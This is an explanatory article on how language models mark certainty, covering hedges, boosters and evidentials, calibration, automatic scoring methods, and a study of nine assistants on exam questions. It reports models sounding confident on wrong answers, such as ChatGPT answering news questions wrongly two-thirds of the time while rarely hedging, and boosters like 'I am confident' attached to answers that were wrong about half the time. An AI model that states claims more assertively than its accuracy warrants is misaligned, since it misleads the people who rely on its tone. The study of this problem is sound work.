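# Hedging, epistemic markers and assertive tone in language model outputs

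## Hedges, boosters, evidentials and plain statements

Epistemic markers are words and phrases that show how sure a speaker is of a claim, or what the claim is based on. A language model asked for the capital of Mauritania can reply "I think it's Nouakchott", "It's definitely Nouakchott", "According to Wikipedia, it's Nouakchott" or just "It's Nouakchott". "I think" is a hedge, which weakens commitment to the claim. "Definitely" is a booster, which strengthens it. "According to Wikipedia" is an evidential, which names the claim's source. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement, which has no epistemic marker.

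All four replies name the same city, but their wording encourages different degrees of trust. That wording can be a poor guide to accuracy, since an assistant can sound sure when it is wrong or hedge an answer that it gets right every time. To measure this mismatch, researchers have to decide what counts as a marker, which linguists have defined in different ways since the 1970s.

### Hedges and boosters in linguistics

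Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, applied the term to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was interested in categories with blurred edges. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider had asked people to rank animals by how well they matched the ideal of a bird; robins came first, chickens and penguins lower, and bats near the bottom. Lakoff noticed that "A robin is sort of a bird" sounds false, because a robin is unquestionably a bird, while "A penguin is sort of a bird" sounds true or close to it. Here "sort of" describes the penguin, so even a speaker who knows everything about penguins can use it. Lakoff's list also includes "very", "literally" and "strictly speaking", which few people would now call hedges.

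Later linguists shifted the term "hedge" towards words that show how certain the speaker is. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) describes two groups of weakening words. Approximators, such as "about" and "kind of", make the content of a claim less precise, as in "She is about forty". Plausibility shields, such as "I think" and "I believe", lower the speaker's commitment to a claim, as in "I think she is forty", which gives an exact age but expresses doubt about it. Not every linguist counts plausibility shields as hedges. Research on how language models express confidence mostly concerns the kind of doubt these shields express.

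The usual definitions of hedge and booster draw heavily on the study of academic prose. For *Stance and engagement*, Hyland (2005) searched 240 research articles from eight disciplines, totalling 1.4 million words, and interviewed researchers in the same fields. He defines hedges as devices such as "possible", "might" and "perhaps" that writers use to withhold complete commitment to a proposition, and boosters as words such as "clearly", "obviously" and "demonstrate" that they use to express certainty. But writers can express certainty as a matter of style. One sociologist told Hyland that "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say".

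Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, defines hedging as either a lack of commitment to the truth of a proposition or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. A biologist who writes that some genes "may contribute" to a mechanism could be reporting the state of the evidence exactly, protecting her reputation in case the claim is wrong, or leaving her colleagues room to disagree. Hyland describes all three motives and adds that it is often impossible to pick out a single one.

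The use of plain statements also depends on genre. Across three disciplines, Hyland found hedges almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks. Textbook authors mostly arrange accepted knowledge and don't need to persuade sceptical experts, so they leave more claims unmarked. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that an unmarked claim still conveys confidence, since a speaker who says "Mo will pass the exam" has expressed some belief that Mo will.

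### Evidentials and the 2023 typology

An evidential concerns the grounds for a claim, which can be good or poor. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) follows the linguist Kasper Boye in dividing epistemic meaning into evidence and commitment. Evidence can be direct ("I saw the keys on the table") or indirect, through inference or report ("Anna told me they were there"). Commitment ranges from full through partial to neutral support. English speakers express commitment with adverbs and adjectives such as "probably" and "certain", verbs such as "know", "believe" and "doubt", and auxiliaries such as "may" and "must".

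Zhou and colleagues built their typology for an experiment on question answering. They gathered phrases from the linguistic literature, their own brainstorming and paid crowd workers, and coded 50 of the phrases for six features. They call markers that lower commitment "weakeners" and markers that raise it "strengtheners".

| Feature | What it records | Phrases on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Weakener or strengthener | Whether the phrase lowers or raises commitment | "Maybe it's"; "Undoubtedly it's" |
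| Plausibility shield | Lower commitment on the speaker's part | "I think it's"; "It could be" |
| Evidential marker | Where the information came from | "I've heard it's"; "Wikipedia says it's" |
| Factive verb | Truth that the speaker takes for granted | "We know it's"; "We realize it's" |
| Source | Whether the phrase mentions a source | "The most recent evidence shows it's" |
| First person | Whether the speaker appears in the phrase | "I read online it's" |

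A booster asserts certainty, whereas a factive verb such as "realize" presupposes that the claim is true. "He realizes Madrid is the capital of France" sounds wrong because nobody can realize something false, while "He believes Madrid is the capital of France" just reports a mistake.

One phrase can have several features. "Wikipedia confirms it's" is a strengthener, an evidential and a factive, and it mentions a source. "Wikipedia suggests it's" mentions the same source but is a weakener. Of the 27 evidential phrases on the list, 17 are weakeners and 10 are strengtheners, so counting every evidential as a hedge will overstate doubt. The list also includes the bare "It's", which is neither a weakener nor a strengthener and corresponds to a plain statement.

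Some of the coding is debatable. "Wikipedia says it's" counts as a weakener, though a reader who trusts Wikipedia could take it as reassurance. "I vaguely remember it's" is labeled factive in a footnote but non-factive in the full list. The experiment added the phrases to the prompt, after the question, to test how they changed the answers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, averaged 47 percent accuracy after weakeners and 40 percent after strengtheners. Because this tested how an old model responded to other people's markers, it doesn't show which markers a model writes by itself.

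### One word, several jobs

The word "may" expresses a possibility in "The road may flood", but in "You may leave your coat here" it gives permission and expresses no doubt. A program that counts the word will treat both uses alike unless it is designed to distinguish them. Hyland calls it hazardous to attribute a particular function to any given form.

"I think" is even harder to interpret, because it can express either doubt or courtesy. Zhou and colleagues read 100 samples of "I think" and "I'm sure" from posts on question-and-answer websites. In answers, people used "I think" 25 times to introduce a polite instruction or correction, as in "I think you meant to write...". In questions, they used "I'm sure" 34 times to admit ignorance or claim to belong to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", written by someone who has not found the error. The sample is small and the categories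 are the researchers' own, but the examples are easy to recognise.

People also hedge more when they address someone of higher social rank, such as a manager, a teacher or a parent, according to the linguistic research that Ulmer and colleagues review. Even a sincere expression of doubt is imprecise. In studies the same paper cites, people used and understood "possible" for probabilities from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42.

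### Disclaimers, abstentions and refusals

Disclaimers, abstentions and refusals are easy to confuse with hedges. A disclaimer is about the speaker's standing, such as "I am not a doctor", and can precede several claims without showing which of them is doubtful. In an abstention, the assistant declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge, for example by saying "I don't know". In a refusal, it withholds the answer for another reason, usually a rule against helping with the request.

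In practice, these categories overlap. "I'm not an expert but maybe it's", another phrase on the 2023 list, combines a disclaimer with the hedge "maybe". "I don't know maybe it's" opens like an abstention but works as a hedge because an answer follows.

Counting hedges and refusals separately shows differences that a single count of "caution" would hide. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, publisher and date. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67 percent of the time, hedged in 7.5 percent of its responses and never declined to answer.

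An invented example shows how the labels work. Suppose a visitor to Paris asks an assistant about the Eiffel Tower and gets these four sentences:

| Sentence | Markers |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and was definitely the tallest structure in the world at the time." | "Definitely": booster, on the claim about height |
| "According to its official website, it is about 330 metres tall." | "According to its official website": evidential with a source. "About": approximator |
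| "I think the top floor closes in strong wind, and the queue may be long in summer." | "I think" and "may": hedges, one on each claim |
| "I'm not a travel agent, but you may bring a small bag, and the stairs cost less than the lift." | "I'm not a travel agent": disclaimer. "May": permission, so no epistemic marker |

Three of the answer's seven claims are plain statements: the tower opened in 1889, visitors may bring a small bag, and the stairs cost less than the lift. The disclaimer does not hedge these claims, because it is about the speaker. Counting the word "may" would give two hedges where there is one, since "may" in the bag rule expresses permission. An evaluator judging the answer as a whole might well call it cautious, even though it gives the prices and the bag rule with no sign of doubt.

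### Default and elicited marking

The markers in an assistant's answers depend partly on how its developers trained it. They first train a base model only to predict text, using a very large collection of documents, and it tends to reproduce the tone of those documents. Each later stage of training can shift that tone. Developers next train the model on requests and suitable answers to produce an instruction-tuned model. Preference training then uses judgments of which of two answers is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those judgments and use its scores to steer the assistant towards answers that people prefer.

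Marking also depends on the prompt. Default marking consists of the markers a model produces without being asked for them. Elicited marking is what it produces when the prompt asks for it, for example with an instruction to add a percentage or to choose from a scale between "almost no chance" and "almost certain". The newspaper test measured default marking, but much of the research measures elicited marking. Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 publications since 2022 and found that most rely on prompting and work only with numerical expressions. Such results show what a model can express on request, but they are poor evidence about the answers ordinary users see, because a model that gives "70 percent" when told to can still write a plain statement when the prompt doesn't ask for a probability.

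### Two senses of calibration

Calibration usually means that expressed confidence matches how often the answers are correct. Ulmer and colleagues give the standard numerical version, in which 45 of every 100 answers with a confidence of 0.45 should be right. The requirement for words is looser, but answers with "probably" should at least be right more often than answers with "possibly".

Faithful calibration compares an answer's wording with the model's intrinsic confidence. Researchers estimate this confidence from the model itself, for instance by asking it the same question many times and checking how often the answers agree. If a model names Nouadhibou as the capital of Mauritania in all twenty tries, an unhedged "It's Nouadhibou" is faithful but wrong, because the capital is Nouakchott. Another model might name Nouakchott eleven times and various other cities nine times. An unhedged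 "It's Nouakchott" from that model would be correct, but unfaithful because it would overstate the model's confidence. Better faithfulness would not help the first model's users, who need it to have better information.

An early attempt to elicit markers shows that they can relate to a model's confidence while having almost no relation to its accuracy. In a side experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3 about 50 sample answers. In one version, a booster followed the answer whenever the model had put more than half its probability on the correct answer; in another, a hedge followed when it had put less than half there. They then tested the model on 100 trivia questions. Hedged answers were right 74 percent of the time and unhedged ones 83 percent, as intended. Answers with boosters were right 80 percent of the time and those without 79 percent. Boosters did go with a narrower spread of probability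 over the possible next words, but they were only loosely related to the model's confidence. On a score of how well the markers followed the model's probabilities, the best booster phrase reached 0.53, against 0.45 for random guessing.

### Do models choose the right word?

Both kinds of calibration assume that a model uses "may" and "must" correctly. Li and colleagues tested that assumption on eight instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models from 2024. Four had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four had 70 or 72 billion.

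The first experiment used 150 short stories. In a typical story, a toy is in a red, a green or a blue box. If the story rules out red and green, the toy "has to" be in the blue box. If it rules out only red, the toy "may" be there. The model had to pick the better expression. Small models scored between 51 and 72 percent and large ones between 80 and 95, where chance is 50. When a model got credit only for getting both versions of a story right, the weakest small model scored 2 percent and the best large one 91. Across the model families, accuracy was higher when "has to" was correct than when "may" was, so the errors leaned towards too much certainty.

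In the second experiment, models chose "know", "believe" or "doubt" to complete sentences such as "I _ Ella will look for the pear in the envelope". The researchers took 30 stories in which somebody moves an object while another character is away, and wrote eight statements about each, some on where the object was and some on where a character would look for it. Small models got 36 to 57 percent right and large ones 61 to 73 percent, where guessing would get a third right. Six of the eight models never got all eight statements about a story right. All did better on facts than on beliefs, partly because of the answer key, since someone who has followed the story closely could reasonably say "I know" where only "I believe" was marked correct.

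Li and colleagues conclude that a weak grasp of these words is one potential reason why models express uncertainty badly. The "may" results support this for the small models, but much less for the two best large ones. Those scored 91 and 95 percent, a little below the 97 to 100 percent that adults reached on a similar task in an earlier study with different stories. Li and colleagues tested only models, and only in English. Their task also covered only a narrow kind of elicited marking, because a model that picks "may" from two options doesn't have to decide whether to hedge, as it would in an ordinary answer.

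## How hedging and assertiveness are measured automatically

Studies of ordinary answers cover thousands of texts, so researchers use software to find the markers or rate the tone. They use word lists, which count fixed words and phrases; classifiers, which learn from examples that people have labelled; LLM judges, which are language models instructed to rate how assertive a text sounds; and mappers, which turn a hedged sentence into a number such as 0.7. The same sentence can count as hedged under one method and fully assertive under another.

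### Word lists

A researcher can compile a word list of hedges and boosters and have a program count how often they occur, usually in proportion to the length of the text. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, applied this method to simulated discussions in which groups of models labelled online comments. For each message, they subtracted the number of hedging cues ("might", "possibly", "seems") from the number of certainty cues ("clearly", "definitely", "must") and divided the result by the number of tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model splits text. A 200-token message with three certainty cues and one hedging cue scores 0.01.

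The formula gives a message with five hedging cues and five assertive cues the same score, zero, as a message with none. Parfenova and colleagues note that it approximates how assertive the language sounds and does not measure true certainty. The score also depends on which text is included. DeepSeek scored as the most hedged model, but the researchers had left its reasoning in the output, which they think may partly explain its low score.

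Hedge lists also differ in which words they include. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models would abandon a correct answer to a multiple-choice question after reading an argument for a wrong option. It searched the models' answers for 25 hedges. Ten express doubt, such as "perhaps", "might" and "unclear". The other 15 mark a contrast or a concession, such as "however", "but", "while" and "admittedly". The list omits "probably", "likely" and "I think". Hyland's definition would exclude "however" and "but", since neither word withholds commitment to a claim.

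*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an even broader list of hedges from a guide to academic writing. The list includes words for frequency and quantity, so "students often use smartphones" would count as hedged.

| List | Examples of hedges | Examples of boosters |
|---|---|---|
| Hyland | "possible", "might", "perhaps" | "clearly", "obviously", "demonstrate" |
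| Parfenova and colleagues | "might", "possibly", "seems" | "clearly", "definitely", "must" |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | "might", "perhaps", "however", "but" | "clearly", "definitely", "therefore", "thus" |
| Writing guide in Tao and colleagues | "might", "probably", "often", "many" | none |

These choices affect what a finding means. Nikeghbal and colleagues report that answers which models later abandoned had a higher density of hedges. Doubt could explain this, but so could the format of the task. A model that compares four options will often write "but" and "while", whether or not it ends up sure of one.

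The matching also causes errors. The program behind *Who Flips?* ignores capitalization and looks for each string anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. It finds "but" in "contribute", "though" in "thought" and "thus" in "enthusiasm", and it counts the month of May as a hedge. Matching only whole words would remove most of these errors. Longer patterns can remove more, for instance by accepting "may have been" but skipping "you may", but somebody has to write and check every pattern, and the patterns will still miss phrases that nobody thought of. Nikeghbal and colleagues call their lists lightweight proxies.

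Word lists have a practical advantage in that anyone can inspect them and get the same counts from the same text years later.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from texts that people have labeled. Researchers adjust a model until its output is close to the labels, then test it on texts they set aside. The labels can be a few broad categories. Tao and colleagues describe a 2022 scheme by Sabrina Mielke and others that sorts responses into "don't know", low confidence and high confidence. They object that it doesn't capture the many degrees of hedging.

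Other researchers train a model to predict a score. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri et al., 2024) compared several models that score assertiveness by their mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and human scores. GPT-4o fine-tuned on human scores rounded to one decimal place had the lowest error. Because such a model processes the whole passage, it can in principle learn that "however" usually just links two sentences. It can also learn quirks of its training texts, so a low error on one kind of writing doesn't guarantee a low error on another.

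Ghafouri and colleagues also had people rate the assertiveness of explanations that GPT wrote in a misinformation task, because an assertiveness score is of little use if readers perceive the tone differently. The project's human-rated texts have since become a test set for LLM judges.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training of its own. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave Gemini Ultra a question and an answer, and instructed it to extract the claim and return a decisiveness score between 0 and 1. They define the score as

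dec(A; R, Q) = Pr[A is true | R, Q],

where Q is the question, R the response and A the claim. In words, it is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the strength of the response alone.

The prompt illustrates the scale with worked examples, all about the episode of the television series *Criminal Minds* in which the character JJ becomes a profiler. An answer that opens with "I think" gets 0.8. An answer that says "either the first or second episode" produces two claims, each scored 0.5. An answer that combines "I'm not really sure about this", "I think" and "may be" gets 0.6.

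Later studies changed the procedure. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) split it into two prompts, one to extract every claim from an answer and another to score each claim. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) studied the text that reasoning models write before their final answer. It dropped the extraction and scored each step as a whole, because it focused more on the reasoning than on the facts mentioned in it.

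Researchers also ask the judge different questions. Yona and colleagues asked how likely the claim is to be true. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, asked how certain the model is about its answer, while Gani and colleagues asked how strongly and confidently the statement presents its arguments. These questions have similar answers for most sentences, but the answers differ for denials. For example, "It is highly unlikely that Sydney is the capital" gives the claim about Sydney a low probability, yet the speaker sounds quite sure.

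The prompt that Gani and colleagues used has this problem. It asks for assertiveness, but it takes its values for hedges from a 2019 survey by Karle Flanagan and Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, in which more than 120 people assigned probabilities to 18 phrases. "Little chance" has a value of about 0.13 in that survey. One of the prompt's examples therefore gives 0.129 to a sentence that begins "There's little chance that anyone other than" and names the supposed director of a film, even though the sentence expresses strong confidence that he directed it.

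The examples are also inconsistent about "likely". Its survey value is 0.71, but the prompt gives 0.267 to a biology sentence saying that certain losses "are likely to play key roles" in evolution. The lower number probably comes from ratings of whole passages, in which people judged tone rather than probability, so the judge would be learning from two different scales.

### Three sentences scored both ways

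The table below applies the list from *Who Flips?* to three invented sentences. The scores in the last column are estimates based on the examples in Gani and colleagues' prompt, not recorded outputs.

| Sentence | Word list | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| "However, Canberra is the capital." | one hedge | about 1.0 |
| "It may help to know this is definitely safe." | one hedge, one booster | close to 1.0 |
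| "It's probably Canberra." | no markers | about 0.69 |

The list ranks the two sentences about Canberra in the wrong order, because the plain statement contains a word listed as a hedge and the one that expresses doubt contains no listed words. In the sentence about safety, "may" applies to whether the information will help, and "definitely" applies to the claim a reader would act on. A score that subtracts hedges from boosters would be zero, the same as for a sentence with no markers.

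Results on real texts give some indirect support for using models as judges. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, measured receptiveness, meaning language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. Hedging is one of its features. They used GPT-5.6 Luna to score each feature in 2,860 texts with human ratings, then estimated a weight for each feature. On held-out texts, their score correlated with the human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.34 for an established software package for measuring receptiveness. Since the ratings concern receptiveness as a whole, the gap doesn't show how much better the model was at spotting hedges.

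### How closely judges agree with people

The usual check is the Pearson correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the scores and ratings fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Gani and colleagues tested two Gemini models on 300 short texts and about 760 longer ones, submitted either one at a time or in batches of 20.

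| Judge | Short texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, single | 0.872 | 0.617 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, batches | 0.884 | 0.629 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, single | 0.436 | 0.599 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, batches | 0.827 | 0.494 |

Gani and colleagues chose Gemini-2.5-Flash, run in batches, for their main experiments. Its scores account for about 78 percent of the variation in human ratings on short texts and 40 percent on long ones, based on the squared correlations. Batching nearly doubled the lighter model's correlation with human ratings on short texts but lowered it on long ones.

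The short-text figure is also easier to reach than it looks. The researchers generated short factual answers, rewrote them to include phrases from the 2019 survey, and compared the judge's scores with the survey's values for those phrases. But the judge's prompt already contains several of those values, along with an explicit statement that "almost certain" conveys more than "very good chance". A high correlation therefore partly shows that the judge can follow its instructions.

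The long texts come from Ghafouri and colleagues' collection, where people rated the passages themselves, so they are a tougher and more realistic test. A passage may contain both firm assertions and expressions of doubt, and its tone can depend on sarcasm or capital letters as much as on hedges. Gani and colleagues then used the judge on reasoning traces, which neither set contains.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compares several judges, each at the best of three temperatures (a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output). Gemini-2.0-Flash agreed most closely with the human ratings, though picking the best temperature for each judge will have slightly inflated the agreement for all of them. Gani and colleagues switched to a newer model because Google was already phasing out Gemini-2.0-Flash when they did their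 work. Once a provider withdraws a judge, nobody can reproduce its scores exactly.

### When an answer avoids the question

An abstention makes no claim whose decisiveness can be measured, and researchers have scored abstentions in opposite ways. In Yona and colleagues' prompt, an answer that "punts" the question has an empty claim and a decisiveness score of 1.0, the maximum. Gani and colleagues kept that score. Ji and colleagues used similar wording but set the score to 0.0.

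The way a study scores abstentions can determine whether it finds that an assistant has become more or less assertive. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, made up of 60 plain statements scored 1.0, 20 hedged guesses scored 0.6, and 20 abstentions. Its average decisiveness is 0.92 if abstentions get the maximum score, 0.72 if they get zero, and 0.90 if the researchers leave them out. If its developers then train it to say "I don't know" in place of the hedged guesses, the average rises to 1.00 under the maximum rule but falls to 0.60 under the zero rule.

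The maximum score makes some sense in the original procedure, because an answer without a claim can't hedge one, and researchers can filter out such answers by their empty claim. It is harder to defend for Gani and colleagues, who don't extract claims. Their prompt lists "not enough information" as an example with a score of 1.0, although it reserves 0.0 for hesitant or non-committal language. A nearby example reads just "supported", so both may be verdicts from a fact-checking task, where "not enough information" is a definite answer. In the middle of a reasoning trace, the same words would more naturally express a gap in knowledge.

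Human raters don't agree about how to score abstentions. When Tao and colleagues collected ratings of how confident sentences sound, they told raters to give 0 to a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't definitively answer that." Some gave it 100. The researchers treated this as a failure to follow the instructions, which it was, but a person could also hear that sentence as a firm statement about what the speaker doesn't know.

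### Turning hedges into confidence values

The simplest mapper is a lookup table that returns 0.69 when a sentence contains "probably". The 2019 survey supplies values for its 18 phrases, but none for "if memory serves" or for a sentence with three hedges. Tao and colleagues aimed to cover this wider range of hedging with a larger dataset of rated sentences.

One study took 200 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to complete uncertainty. The study used 10,000 of the 40,000 resulting sentences. Five paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each one from 0 to 100, based only on wording and tone.

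To filter the ratings, the researchers first identified workers who had consistently given refusals a zero, and calculated the average and standard deviation of those workers' ratings at each confidence level. They then discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average for its level, which left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. The final test set contains the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. Of these, 988 are at the moderate level, 64 at the high level and 11 at complete uncertainty.

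The filter removed careless work, but it will also have removed honest disagreement, so the remaining ratings agree with one another more than ordinary readers' ratings would. Some odd ratings remain. For example, one published item is a refusal to confirm a date, and its five ratings range from 25 to 45, although the instructions called for 0.

In another pair of examples, raters scored a plain statement that a meeting took place in South Carolina at 70 to 85, and a sentence with the booster "I'm positive that" higher, at 85 to 95. Gani and colleagues' prompt tells the judges to give the plain statement "The answer is 100" the maximum score of 1.0, so adding "definitely" can't raise it.

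The mapper uses DistilRoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to convert the sentence into a list of numbers, which a final layer reduces to one value between 0 and 1. Tao and colleagues trained one version on the confidence levels that the writing models had been told to express, and another on human ratings of sentences outside the test set. They compared both with GPT-5 as a judge, which they gave either Yona and colleagues' prompt or a direct request for a confidence score based on tone.

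| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error, in points out of 100 | Cost of scoring SimpleQA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Yona and colleagues' prompt | 278 | 17 | $3.12 | 638 s |
| GPT-5, direct request | 183 | 14 | $0.53 | 678 s |
| Mapper trained on intended levels | 85 | 9 | near zero | 1.3 s |
| Mapper trained on human ratings | 51 | 7 | near zero | 1.3 s |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. The mapper's lead is large, but the comparison was uneven because its better version was trained on ratings collected in the same way as the test ratings, while the judges had to estimate how these workers used the scale. For example, the workers' instructions gave 60 for "I believe", whereas Yona and colleagues' prompt gives 0.8 for "I think". The test also had only 64 sentences at the high level, so it gives little evidence about how well the mapper handles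 plain or boosted statements.

The rule on evasive answers may account for much of the difference between the two GPT-5 rows. If the judge gave a score of 100 to all 11 sentences at the complete-uncertainty level and the raters had given them 0, those sentences would add 68 points to the mean squared error. The gap between the two prompts is 95 points.

A single value also can't show how widely readers differ over the same hedge, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) maps each sentence to a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and a larger sum α + β means readers agree more closely. A phrase with α = 6 and β = 4 has the same mean, 0.6, as one with α = 60 and β = 40, but its readings are about three times as spread out.

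To build their dictionary of hedges, Yeh and colleagues had several language models, rather than people, each rate every sentence three times. The spread they recorded shows how much the models disagree, and people may not disagree about the same phrases or to the same degree.

### Density, share of answers and score per claim

Even two error-free methods can produce figures that can't be compared, because they count different things. For example, one invented answer has 20 words and makes a single claim, which is hedged, while another has 200 words and makes 20 claims, four of them hedged. Each hedged claim gets a decisiveness score of 0.6 and each unhedged claim gets 1.0.

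| Quantity | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 1 | 4 |
| Hedges per 100 words | 5 | 2 |
| Contains a hedge | yes | yes |
| Share of claims with a hedge | 100% | 20% |
| Average score per claim | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The long answer has four times as many hedges as the short one, but it is more assertive when measured by hedge density or by score per claim. A study that reports the share of answers with at least one hedge would count the two equally. That share also tends to rise with answer length, because longer answers have more places for a hedge.

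Word lists can supply the first three rows, but they don't identify which claim a hedge applies to. Judges that extract claims first can supply the last row, but a score of 0.6 doesn't show whether the answer used "I think" or "probably". A classifier or judge that rates a whole passage gives it one number, and a mapper gives each sentence one number. "It's definitely in Australia, and I think it's Canberra" would get a single number even though it contains both a firm claim and a doubtful one.

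## How nine assistants marked certainty on exam questions

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a study of nine assistants answering exam questions. Its main measure is the share of answers that contain a hedge or a booster. The first author, Kaitlyn Zhou, also led the 2023 typology of markers. The researchers ran the models between June and November 2023, so the results are dated. Three models came from OpenAI (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and text-davinci-003), three from Anthropic (Claude 1, Claude 2 and Claude Instant) and three from Meta (LLaMA-2 in three sizes).

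### Prompts and search patterns

The questions came from MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, including computer security and clinical knowledge. The researchers used 284 questions, about five per subject, and combined each with 49 prompts. One prompt gave only the subject, the question, the options and the word "Answer:". Eight others also asked the model to explain its reasoning, 24 asked it to indicate its certainty, and 16 mentioned both reasoning and certainty. With nine models, that makes 9 × 49 × 284 = 125,244 queries.

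To find the markers, the researchers read the answers, noted phrases that expressed certainty or doubt, and wrote search patterns for them. They then checked a random sample of 100 matches by hand. They did this six times, until the patterns were more than 90 percent accurate. The final list had 76 boosters and 105 hedges. Because the list came from the models' answers, it includes phrases that a linguist might not think of, such as "certainty level: high". The hand checks covered only phrases that the patterns caught, so they were a poor way to find phrases that the patterns missed.

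The most common booster was "I am confident", with 4,585 occurrences, and the most common hedge was "I'm not sure", with 2,338. Some phrases are harder to interpret. "I know", the third most common booster, can introduce an intermediate fact rather than the final answer. "Seems unlikely" counts as a hedge, but in a multiple-choice test a model can use it to dismiss an option, which makes its chosen answer sound more certain.

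### Few markers without a request

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Answers with any marker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 5% |
| Reasoning requested | 8 | 16% |
| Markers requested | 24 | 71% |
| Reasoning and markers requested | 16 | 57% |

Zhou and colleagues also give a single figure of 65 percent for the two groups that requested markers, which is the average of 71 and 57 percent, weighted by the number of prompts. The group that combined reasoning and markers may have scored lower because some of its prompts mention certainty only in passing. One is an instruction to show how the model got to its answer, "even if you're 100% certain about every step".

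The 5 percent figure is the study's only measurement of how often the assistants marked certainty when given only the question, and it comes from one prompt and 2,556 answers, about 2 percent of the total. The prompt also left little room for a marker, because it listed four options and ended in "Answer:", which invites a reply such as "(A)". The researchers counted such replies as plain statements. Few people talk to a chatbot that way, so the figure is weak evidence for the paper's claim that most of the answers users saw had no information about uncertainty.

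When the models used markers, boosters were more common than hedges. Averaged over the models and every prompt except the plain one, 20 percent of answers had a booster and 14 percent had a hedge. Six of the nine models used significantly more boosters than hedges. Boosters remained more common at the highest temperature settings, which the researchers tested because more random output might have weakened the tendency. These averages mostly describe markers that the prompts elicited, because 40 of the 48 prompts behind them mention certainty in some form.

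### Right and wrong answers per 100

Answers with boosters were right 53 percent of the time and answers with hedges 32 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, use the term "marker confidence" for a model's observed accuracy when it uses a given marker. The 2023 models' marker confidence was higher for boosters than for hedges, as it should be, but 53 percent is low for phrases like "I am certain".

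Boosters and hedges appeared in nearly the same number of wrong answers, because boosters were more common but answers containing them were less often wrong. Out of 100 answers, 20 had a booster, and 47 percent of those were wrong, or 9.4 confident errors. Another 14 had a hedge, and 68 percent of those were wrong, or 9.5 hedged errors. Zhou and colleagues also report that 17 percent of all wrong answers had a booster. If 9.4 errors are 17 percent of the total, there were about 55 per 100 answers, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

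| Marker | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 20 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 17% |
| Hedge | 14 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 17% |
| Neither | 66 | about 30 | about 36 | about 66% |

A wrong answer was therefore about as likely to have a booster as a hedge, and most wrong answers had neither. The sums are approximate because they combine rounded averages over many prompts and assume that no answer had both kinds of marker.

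The table also shows that boosters such as "I am certain" added little, and were a less useful signal of accuracy than hedges such as "I'm not sure". Answers with neither marker were right about 45 percent of the time. Accuracy was roughly eight percentage points higher for answers with a booster and about 13 points lower for answers with a hedge.

In one test, 25 participants relied on plain statements 86 percent of the time, almost as often as on statements with boosters (89 percent) and far more often than on hedged ones (10 percent).

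### Problems with the design

The "neither" row in the table combines answers that had no marker with answers whose marker the researchers counted as neither a booster nor a hedge. Across the 48 prompts, 57 percent of answers had some marker, but boosters and hedges account for at most 34 points of that, so at least 23 percent of answers must have had a marker of another kind. The researchers describe a middle class of "weakened strengtheners", which express partial certainty, and this class appears to have been larger than either boosters or hedges. Phrases such as "I'm fairly certain" and "I'm pretty sure" seem to belong there. Participants disagreed about how far to trust such phrases, relying on the first 64 percent of the time and on the second 52 percent. Counting the middle class as boosters or as hedges would greatly change the balance between the two.

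Some prompts also asked for a particular tone. The 16 prompts on reasoning and certainty come in eight pairs, where one version leans towards doubt and the other towards certainty. For example, one asks for an explanation "using expressions of uncertainty" and the other "using expressions of certainty". A model that uses a booster in a wrong answer after the second instruction is following the prompt. The other 24 prompts are more neutral, since they offer a choice between a hedge and a booster and vary which comes first. Under those prompts, 24 percent of answers had a booster and 15 percent had a hedge, so the preference for boosters doesn't depend on the leading prompts.

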